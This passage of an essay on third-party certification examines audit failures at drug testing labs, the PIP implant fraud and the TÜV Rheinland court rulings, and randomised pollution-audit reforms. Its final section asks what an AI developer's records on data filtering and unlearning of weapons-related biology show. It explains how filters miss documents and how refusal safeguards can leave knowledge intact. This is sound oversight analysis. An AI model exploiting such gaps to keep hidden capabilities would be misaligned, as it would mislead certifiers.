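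Synapse also replied that several regulators had inspected it before without finding the falsified data, and that audits by its clients and independent monitors had reported nothing critical. This was a poor defence, but it is useful evidence that those inspections and audits had achieved little.

In 2025 the agency rejected all in vitro studies (those done outside the body) from Raptim Research in Navi Mumbai. Raptim had measured how well drugs passed through samples of donated human skin. According to the FDA (2025), eight donors in two studies for different clients, done about a month apart, had nearly identical results. Most differences at individual time points were below 20%, Raptim's own limit for deciding whether a repeat measurement matched the original. Yet pieces of skin from a single donor often gave quite different results.

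Raptim commissioned an outside audit, which reported no evidence that the laboratory had reused samples. The FDA was not persuaded, because it would not expect study records to document how someone had falsified the data.

Between April 2016 and March 2025 the FDA issued four public notices covering five such laboratories, starting with Semler Research. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* listed no further cases as of September 2026. Patterns in the data, more than the timing of visits, exposed the falsification at Synchron and Raptim. Regulators compared the laboratories' own results across volunteers and studies in ways the laboratories had apparently not anticipated. Such comparisons are cheaper than repeating a study and can cover many applications at once, but they work best against careless forgery. Synapse already had software for finding overlapping results, and a dishonest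 laboratory could use a similar program to make its fabricated data look more natural.

### Did patients come to harm?

Neither regulator found evidence that the medicines tested by Synapse had harmed patients. The European agency suspended most of them because no reliable evidence showed they were equivalent to the originals. The FDA, which had found no safety signal in reports from patients and doctors, left the affected generics on the US market but stopped rating them as interchangeable with the brand, and gave companies a year to submit new studies.

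Such reports may not reveal a weak drug. When a reporter pointed this out at the 2008 Ranbaxy briefing, an FDA official agreed that it was hard to tell how much drug a pill contained and said this was why product testing was important. Patients who do not improve may also blame their illness rather than the drug.

A 2025 study by John Gray of Ohio State University and colleagues covered 2,443 generic drugs. It compared versions made in emerging economies, 93% of them in India, with equivalent versions made in advanced economies, 81% of them in the United States, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India have*. The researchers linked each drug to the plant that made it and counted reports of severe harm in the FDA's database. They included only the most serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability and death,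 and adjusted for the volume of drugs sold, according to the Kelley School of Business.

The predicted number of severe events was 54.3% higher for drugs made in emerging economies. According to a passage of the study quoted in Business Standard, older Indian generics accounted for the entire difference. Gray suggested that falling prices pressure manufacturers to cut costs, which can damage quality. He also said there were good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States, and that the researchers were not "bashing India in any way".

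The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance rejected the study as "ill-researched", objecting that the FDA's database records events associated with a drug without proving that the drug caused them, according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study linking Indian generics to higher*. The objection is fair. Comparing versions of the same drug rules out many other explanations, but the versions may have gone to different kinds of patients, and problems with some versions may have been more likely to be reported. The researchers did not test any tablets.

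The study also provides little evidence about falsified applications. A generic approved on false absorption data could be inferior as soon as it went on sale, so a difference found only among older drugs fits Gray's explanation better than it fits falsification. If he is right, even accurate application data would not guarantee the quality of tablets made years later.

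## What happens when the certifier examines only the quality system?

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. From October 2002 it filled many of them with a cheap gel it made from industrial silicone, while its documents described a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified PIP from 1997 until the fraud came to light in March 2010. In its statement *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that it certified PIP's quality management system, as European law required for this type of device, and never tested the implants.

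### How PIP obtained the CE mark

A medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the European Union. For riskier devices the maker must involve a notified body, an inspection organisation that a member state has designated for the task. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, the highest risk class. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes the route that PIP used, known as full quality assurance:

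1. The maker hires a notified body of its choice.
2. The notified body audits the quality system and visits the factory. It must presume that a system is adequate if it follows the relevant European standards.
3. For a Class III device, the notified body also examines a design dossier, which describes the product and its manufacture. It may ask for further tests.
4. The maker puts the CE mark on its products.
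5. The notified body returns periodically to check that the maker still applies the approved system. It may arrive unannounced and run tests.

Under this route, an implant could get the CE mark without anyone outside the company opening an implant. The EU's AI Act has a similar route.

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, according to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). On 15 March 2004, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design of the silicone implant. The design dossier specified NuSil gel, but PIP bought none that year.

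### What the inspectors saw

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between November 1998 and March 2006, all announced. The dates appear in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Three visits came after PIP started using its own gel. Before each of these, PIP switched production to the approved process and prepared documents that mentioned only the approved silicone. The auditors received design dossiers, batch records and manufacturing instructions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). PIP fooled inspectors from the French authorities in the same way.

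But when PIP staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's purchasing database, they left the NuSil entries as they were. Those entries showed a sharp fall in purchases from 2002 and none in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the silicone implants. The criminal investigation also found that employees hid the unapproved gel only once they knew an audit was coming.

| Check | What it would probably have revealed |
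|---|---|
| Compare NuSil purchases with the number of implants made | Far too little approved gel for the implants produced |
| Ask NuSil how much gel it had delivered | The same shortfall, from a source outside PIP |
| Visit the factory without notice | The unapproved gel in use |
| Analyse the gel in finished implants | A different material from the one in the dossier |

The first check needed only PIP's own records, but TÜV Rheinland told the Cour de cassation that auditors would have had to separate the filling gel from many other raw materials, including other NuSil products, and then allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It argued that this made sense only if there was already a reason for suspicion. That objection is fair when purchases are slightly low, but much weaker for a year with no purchases after a long decline. An auditor could at least have asked PIP where the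 gel was coming from.

NuSil's answer would have been better evidence than PIP's database, for the same reason that a bank's reply would have been better than a trustee's letter at Wirecard. Testing the implants would have been even more direct, but only if the auditor chose the samples, because PIP could have made a few good implants for a tester just as it made good batches for an inspection.

### How the fraud came to light

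The first clue was an abnormal rise in ruptures among implants already in patients, which led to more frequent inspections of PIP's factories, according to the medical study *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse*. On 16 and 17 March 2010 the French health products agency, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP and found that it had made many implants with a gel other than NuSil's. The agency issued an alert on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day. The French health ministry later recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud in 2013.

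The reinsurer Gen Re puts the number of potential claimants worldwide at more than 400,000. About 5,000 women received the implants in Germany, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. These figures count women who may have been exposed, many of whom may never have had a rupture.

Estimates of the rupture rate for PIP's silicone implants depend heavily on how doctors looked for ruptures. TÜV Rheinland cited a French government report that put the cumulative rate at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, based on reported incidents. This was similar to other makers' rates, and it rose only at the end of 2009. *MRI for PIP implant rupture* (Helyar, McWilliams and colleagues, 2012) reviewed scans of 145 patients at a London hospital and found ruptures in 30 (21%), only four of whom had symptoms.

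The two figures are not directly comparable, because the London scans took place years later, when the implants were older, and the women who came for scans may not have been typical. Even so, a reporting system that depends on patients noticing something wrong would have missed most of the ruptures in the London group. The low official rate before 2009 was therefore weak evidence that the implants were sound.

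The literature review in *Recurrent 8-Year Ongoing Unilateral Breast Seroma Formation after PIP Implant Removal* cites another study, which found ruptures in 35.2% of patients and 21.3% of implants over an average of 7.8 years. Rupture rates differed significantly between implants inserted before 2003 and later ones, which suggests that the change of gel mattered. The review says that the industrial silicone has not proved irritating or toxic to cells, whereas the Cour de cassation described the gel as inflammatory. The evidence for ruptures is stronger than the evidence that the gel was toxic. Women also suffered anxiety and further operations because nobody could tell them what their implants contained.

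### What a certifier owes to patients

PIP was insolvent, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the substitution if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required.

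In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read business records. The directive required it to visit the factory and carry out periodic inspections, but only permitted these further checks. The court rejected several parties' conclusion that the checks were entirely optional, because a notified body also had to suspend or withdraw a certificate if the maker no longer met the requirements. That obligation would be "a dead letter" if the body could ignore evidence of a problem. A notified body therefore had a duty to be alert and to take "all the steps necessary" when evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

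The judges also held that the procedure exists to protect patients. But the directive had no rule on compensation, so national law would determine whether patients could claim damages from a careless notified body.

Under this compromise, a notified body did not have to examine the purchase records or the product until it had some evidence, even though the best evidence of a substitution is likely to be there. A competent fraudster would make sure that the notified body had no evidence that required it to look.

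### The German rulings

The German judges applied the compromise strictly. In June 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal because it saw no breach of duty by TÜV Rheinland. An American warning from 2001 concerned implants filled with salt water, and TÜV Rheinland learned of it only in 2011. A British report concerned soya oil. Schmitt also argued that silicone was dangerous and easy to swap unnoticed, but the judges considered this risk too abstract to require extra checks.

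The judges did not consider the details of a French regulator's report, because Schmitt had submitted it in the lower courts without explaining what it contained, and German procedure did not allow her to rely on those details at the last stage. Her defeat is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that there were no warning signs.

In a second case, which went better for patients, a health insurer wanted TÜV Rheinland to repay €50,287 for operations on 26 women. In *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof ruled that German medical device law protects patients and that a notified body can in principle be liable to them. The judges reasoned that if only the manufacturer could sue, a notified body would risk a claim for being too strict but none for being too lax. A lower court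 still had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had done anything wrong.

TÜV Rheinland announced in November 2023 that the last German claim against it had failed, after more than 240 decisions in its favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

### The French rulings

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021; Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In February 2021 the Aix court upheld the company's liability to 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total. It rejected claims from another 6,205 who had not shown that they had the certified model. Three months later, the Paris court also found TÜV Rheinland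 liable, but only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault. Its auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department from November 2004. The missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and the judges accepted that such a visit would have exposed the fraud.

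They nevertheless cancelled the order for damages. The Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have noticed the anomaly before November 2004. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon to settle the consequences. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports two more rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that the facts called for. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Chambers, 2026) cites both. Individual awards can be much larger than the provisional payments. *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, 2023) reports awards to 13 women ranging from €7,000 to more than €37,000.

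The French and German courts disagreed mainly about the facts. Both accepted that a notified body must act on signs of trouble. In Schmitt's case, the parties agreed that TÜV Rheinland had not regularly read PIP's business records, and the German judges saw no sign of trouble that should have made it do so. In France, the auditors had looked at purchasing, so they could see the sign of trouble. The French conclusion seems right on those facts, but the rule awkwardly exposes a notified body that reads purchase records carelessly to more liability than one that avoids them.

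TÜV Rheinland maintains that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud that a private inspection body could not have detected. The French criminal courts did convict PIP's managers of defrauding it. But an auditor can be both deceived and careless, and PIP's deception did not extend to the NuSil purchase records.

### Unannounced audits and sample tests

The European Commission had tried to tighten inspections before the Schmitt ruling. Its 2013 recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, set benchmarks for unannounced audits because notified bodies interpreted the directive differently. The ruling then created doubt about whether such audits were necessary, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*.

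The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation removed much of that doubt for devices under the new rules. It required notified bodies to carry out at least one unannounced audit every five years and to test a sample of devices or of material from the production line. For Class III devices, the regular inspections also had to include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of the quantities bought with the number of finished devices. TÜV Rheinland had called this comparison too complex to make without prior suspicion.

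It is unclear how much fraud these rules have caught or deterred, but the PIP case suggests what they could do. PIP used its own gel for about seven and a half years, so a five-yearly unannounced audit would have happened at least once, though possibly not until 2007. The yearly comparison of quantities could have revealed a discrepancy by the end of 2004. A maker that expected this comparison could invent NuSil purchases, and the notified body would then have to check with NuSil. The maker could also buy the approved gel and throw it away, but then using a cheaper gel would save no money.

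## Does independent checking make auditors report truthfully?

The Boeing, Enron, Wirecard, Ranbaxy and PIP cases are well known because they went wrong. They show how a certifier can approve a defective product on satisfactory records, but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates audits that were right. They are also a poor guide to remedies. Companies with honest accounts and sound implants choose and pay their certifiers, just as Enron, Wirecard and PIP did, so these failures alone don't show whether that arrangement caused them. To find out, researchers need to take a group of ordinary firms, have some of them audited differently, and compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

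### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) had all three in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board.

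The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

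The experiment covered all 473 plants that the researchers found eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new scheme in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
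2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These spot-checks were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

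Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also spot-checked plants under the old scheme, and the auditors there had no warning that this might happen. The researchers had two readings of the same pollutant at the same outlet, whereas the FAA's alternating weeks at Boeing compared two certifiers' findings on different aircraft.

### False readings under the two schemes

The results below are approximate, because they combine estimates from a regression.

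| Scheme | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to spot-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new scheme therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. It also made reports of compliance more reliable. Under the old scheme, 44% of all readings were actually over the limit. If auditors never invented a violation, about 34% of the readings they reported as compliant were over the limit (29/85). Under the new scheme, the proportion was about 8% (5/67).

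Under the old scheme, auditors' false readings clustered just below the legal limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. For dust in chimney smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' spot-checks. Plants aiming just below the limit to save money would not explain this difference, because the spot-checks would then have clustered there too, and 59% of them exceeded the limit. Under the new scheme, 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the spot-checks.

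A mismatch between two readings does not prove that anyone lied, because pollution varies from day to day. But ordinary variation should make the auditor's reading too high about as often as too low. A more serious objection is that plants knew when the auditor was coming, as Ranbaxy did with the FDA, and could run their filters properly that day, so that even an honest auditor would record a misleadingly clean reading. But such preparation can hardly explain most of the 29-point gap. Plants under the new scheme also knew the date and had more reason to prepare, because they had not chosen their auditor, yet their gap was only about 5 points.

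About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the results to represent all the plants, the estimated drop in false compliance was 19 points instead of 23, which is still large.

The 29% is a valid base rate for these plants because the researchers did not select them for having failed. But everyone involved already considered Gujarat's audit system poor, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for aircraft or medical devices. The experiment provides better evidence that a bad audit system can improve than it does about how common bad audit systems are.

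### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme, and nearly all of the improvement was in water. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, it was about 200 milligrams per litre, while the legal limit was 30.) The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old scheme, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

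The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but many still exceeded the limit. This is consistent with how the pollution board punished violations. It threatened a plant with closure or ordered its electricity cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Truthful reports therefore exposed mainly the worst polluters to these penalties. If the regulator had been unwilling to act on the reports, better audits might have made them more accurate without reducing pollution.

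China saw a similar pattern with automatic emissions monitors. Sensors at the plants send regulators continuous readings, but the plants have enough control over the equipment to make the readings look good. *Monitoring by Monitoring* (2026) studies what happened when the government added third-party checks on data quality. Manipulation fell and reported emissions rose, which suggests that plants had been under-reporting them. Emissions later declined, and the surrounding air became measurably cleaner. A regulator who looked only at the first reports after such a reform could wrongly conclude that it had increased pollution.

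### Which of the four changes mattered?

The Gujarat researchers introduced the changes as a package, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or spot-checks. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Spot-checks do little if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory bill will be tempted to invent readings no matter who assigned the job.

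Auditors in the new scheme were paid for accuracy only from the second year, when the pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the trend. The bonus could explain the jump, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that spot-checks improved accuracy. Auditors working under the old scheme became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

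The design rules out the explanation that the new scheme attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new scheme. The same people, with the same training and equipment, gave different answers depending on who had hired them and who might check. This is evidence against certifiers relying on qualifications and codes of ethics to keep auditors honest.

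The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but the estimates rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs. They also followed the scheme for only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

India has since adopted one of the four changes nationally. Under rules that the environment ministry issued in August 2025, registered auditors are assigned at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* recounts that the Gujarat researchers had promoted their findings within Indian government agencies, but this does not establish that their work influenced the rules. Law and Other Things' *The Environment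 Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The experiment does not show how much random assignment will achieve without the other three changes.

### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian municipalities must have an outside accountant review their budgets, and mayors used to control the appointment. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw but left the rules on auditors' pay unchanged. The draw took effect in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ended. Because those end dates had nothing to do with the reform, Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with similar towns that had not yet switched.

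The draw left fewer auditors with close local ties. The share living in the town they audited fell from 31% before the reform to below 1% afterward, and the share with the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to about 1%. Across 5,603 municipalities, the switch raised net budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because towns collected more property tax. The gains were larger where the old auditors had been at greatest risk of capture.

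The reform also nearly ended reappointment. Before it, 57% of auditors were reappointed, so some of the effect may come from auditors no longer hoping for a second term rather than from the draw itself. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not whether the auditors' reports were true, and these auditors advise on budgets as well as check them. The effects were larger when auditors had more expertise, so a draw that assigns an inexperienced auditor loses some of the benefit. In 2019 large municipalities won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees, which suggests that politicians noticed the difference.

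*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* (Pensamiento and Valdés) reports an experiment that separated the effect of being chosen by a supplier from the effect of being paid by it, with paid participants acting as suppliers and auditors. Being paid by the supplier did not by itself make auditors more lenient, but being both chosen and paid by it did, especially when the evidence about the supplier looked bad. The chosen auditors did not think better of the supplier than the others did, so they apparently recognised the bad signs and did it a favour anyway.

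Some evidence from real factories suggests that who pays for an audit affects what auditors report, even when the factory doesn't choose the auditor. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. The buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and the result held after the researchers excluded the few audits where the factory might have picked the auditor. Perhaps auditors see a paying factory as a possible source of future business, unlike a stranger in an experiment. The laboratory result implies that a regulator could let the maker keep paying for audits and take away only its choice of auditor, but that may not be enough in practice.

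The 8% amounts to only about half a violation per audit. But unlike the Gujarat team, Short and colleagues had no repeat inspections, so they could compare auditors' findings with each other but not with the actual violations. The difference between auditors could be small even if they all missed most violations.

### Inspectors who return

In the same factory data, auditors recorded 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. They recorded more when the team was better trained or included women. Surprise visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

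A drop in recorded violations is ambiguous, because the factory may have improved. Short and colleagues allowed for the number of earlier audits, which makes that explanation less likely for the returning auditors, but they could not observe the factories independently. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) compared inspections of medical device plants over seven years with later product recalls, an outcome outside the inspector's control. According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball argued that recalls are a more objective measure because they are hard to manipulate.

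Inspection results predicted recalls well on an investigator's first visit to a plant, but much less reliably on repeat visits. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall was 21% higher when the same investigator inspected a plant a second time, and 57% higher after a third inspection. In *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma that this increase did not depend on whether the investigator had given the plant a good or a bad result. Siemsen suggested that plants may relax their standards once managers know the investigator.

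The 57% figure is the less certain of the two because Ball and colleagues had 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random. If it tended to send the same person back to troublesome plants, those plants would have had more recalls anyway. Still, the finding fits the Italian and factory evidence, and rotating inspectors costs little. The main drawback is that a new inspector knows the plant less well. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of several years may be better than annual ones where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books.

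### Do certified firms perform better?

The medical device study is also good evidence for process inspection. FDA investigators look largely at a device plant's procedures and records, and the findings of investigators new to a plant predicted which plants would later recall products. The procedures and records must therefore have contained information about quality, at least for someone who had not seen them before.

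Repeated audits may improve factories too. In the supply-chain data, compared with a factory's first audit, the second found about 0.9 fewer violations, the third 2.2 fewer and the fourth 2.8 fewer. The average for all audits was 6.5. Factories may have fixed what the auditors found, but they may also have learned what to hide, and those that never improved may have lost their customers and dropped out of the data. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016), the same researchers looked for conditions under which codes of conduct and monitoring are associated with better labour standards, which implies that the benefit is not automatic.

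A simpler approach is to compare certified firms with uncertified ones, but firms decide whether to seek a certificate. Suppose half of 1,000 firms are well run and have a defect rate of 2%, while the other half are badly run and have a rate of 10%. If 60% of the well-run firms and 20% of the badly run ones get certified, and certification changes nothing, the average defect rate will be 4% among certified firms and 7.3% among the rest. A researcher comparing the two groups could easily conclude, wrongly, that certification cut defects almost in half.

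Adjusting for size and industry helps only if they reflect how well a firm is run, which is hard to measure. Comparing each firm before and after certification removes permanent differences between firms, but a firm may seek a certificate at the same time as new managers are making other improvements. A better comparison uses a rule that firms do not control, like the size threshold that Iliev used to study audits of financial controls after Enron.

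Whether selection is a problem depends on what the certificate is used for. In the example, a customer choosing a supplier is right to prefer a certified one, because certified firms have fewer defects on average. But a regulator who made certification compulsory because of the same figures would gain nothing. All 1,000 firms would be certified, their average defect rate would still be 6%, and customers could no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

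## What would the file on an AI knowledge-removal pipeline show, and what could it miss?

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. A certifier can't easily tell from the weights what a model knows, which is another reason to start with the developer's records. The contents of those records depend on whether the developer used data filtering or unlearning.

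### Filtering the data

Most filtering happens before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the process in unusual detail. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, wanted models to be ignorant of biology related to weapons. They worked in six steps:

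1. Define the subject. They started from 24,453 documents that another team had collected on potentially dangerous biology.
2. Build the filter. A language model extracted key terms from these documents. The researchers also trained a classifier, a small model that judges whether a document is about the subject, on 198,184 examples.
3. Screen the data. A program searched every document for the key terms and flagged those with two or more.
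4. Remove or replace documents. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main dataset.
5. Train the model from scratch on the remaining text.
6. Control later data. A shorter final stage of training used more specialised text, which needed its own filter.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter summary, reports about 6,000 terms on the list and more than 400 million documents. A developer that works this way can give a certifier the definition, the terms, the classifier's test scores, the number of documents removed, a training log and an inventory of later data.

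These records can be accurate and still leave a lot out. About 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went into the training data without further review. If some of these documents discussed the subject using other terms, the log would show only that they had passed.

The final-stage data are also easy to overlook. The researchers trained another model with the same strict filter in the main stage but a more lenient filter in the final stage, which allowed the classifier to let flagged documents through. The lenient filter removed 4.96% of the final-stage documents, while the strict one removed 9.36%. A file that covered only the main stage would look the same for both models.

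EleutherAI says it could be fairly open because the biology it removed was a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. A developer that filters out real weapons material has good reason to keep its list of terms secret.

A filter's test scores can mislead too. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked a Claude model to write harmful and harmless ones and tested several classifiers on these. The best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed harmful documents and false alarms.

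The best classifier needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset, so Chen and colleagues used a lighter one that had scored 0.94, and tried adding the best one as a second step. The model trained on data filtered in both steps did slightly better on questions about these weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents were too different from the invented ones. A certifier who read only the classifier scores would have had no warning of this result.

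They also read samples of the documents the filter had flagged and found the flags correct. This is a useful check for false alarms, but it cannot reveal what the filter missed.

The researchers settled on the cheaper classifier alone. It lowered the model's score on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They correctly report this as a 33% relative reduction, but two-thirds of the advantage remained.

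### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer starts with a billion documents, 100,000 of them about the banned subject, and its filter catches 95% of those. The other 5,000 stay in the training data. The developer can truthfully report the 95% figure and may have followed every step of its procedure, but a certifier still does not know whether 5,000 documents are enough to teach the model the subject.

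Whether a filter removes a fact completely depends partly on how many documents repeat it. If a fact appears in 50 documents, and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it will catch all 50 only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). One missed document may not be enough to teach a model the fact, since the model may need to see it more than once. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that misses a document in an unusual format will probably miss its copies too.

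The number of documents removed is not much help. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it will remove about 10.1 million in total, fewer than 1% of them on the banned subject. A developer could honestly report removing ten million documents, and a reader could easily mistake that number for evidence of thoroughness.

The remaining 5,000 would also be hard to find by reading. They would make up about one in 198,000 of the documents left, so a random spot-check of 10,000 would contain none of them about 95% of the time. A certifier would have to check roughly 600,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

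The 95% may also be wrong, because a developer can estimate it only from documents whose subject it already knows. Suppose there are 100,000 banned documents, and the filter catches 95% of the 80,000 in plain English but only half of the 20,000 that are badly scanned or in other languages. A developer that tests the filter only on plain English will report 95%, although the filter caught 86% overall and missed 14,000 documents.

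*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an experiment in filtering tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, instead of whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion weights, this made learning medicine, the banned subject, take about 7,000 times as much computing power. Such a filter could remove a dangerous passage from an otherwise harmless document, but it would still have to detect the passage.

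### Unlearning a subject

A developer can instead change a model that has already learned the subject. This takes four steps, each with its own record:

1. Choose what to forget and what to keep. The record is a forget set of documents that the model should lose, and a retain set that it should keep.
2. Run the algorithm. The record is the method, its settings and a log of the changes.
3. Evaluate the result. The record is a set of test scores from before and after.
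4. Release the model. The record identifies the version released.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, distinguishes two standards. One is exact unlearning, which requires a result indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Because training involves chance, the same data can produce many slightly different models. Exact unlearning must therefore produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining by the same method would.

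The obvious way to do this is to retrain the whole model, which is very expensive. A cheaper way is to split the data into parts from the start, train a separate small model on each part, and combine the models. The developer then has to retrain only the small models whose data included the documents to be forgotten.

Approximate unlearning requires only that a model's weights or answers be close to those of a retrained one. O'Brien and colleagues tried a related method called circuit breaking, which adds small adjustable parts to the model and trains them so that its internal activity changes greatly on harmful text but little on harmless text.

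Even exact unlearning can leave a model with knowledge of the subject, because it removes only the influence of the documents in the forget set. If that set also omitted the 5,000 missed documents, the developer could retrain without the other 95,000 and fully meet the definition of exact unlearning, but the model could still learn the subject from the 5,000.

The developer also has some choice in how to evaluate the model. Xue and colleagues found no standard method for verifying unlearning, and they cite research in which a model passed one test and failed another. They warn that a provider could present only the results that make it look compliant.

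A developer may also leave the knowledge in place and block access to it. In June 2026, Anthropic explained in a system card, a document describing a model's training and testing, that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. These safeguards may well be sensible, but a certifier could not take Fable 5's refusals as evidence that the knowledge was gone.

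### What developers have published

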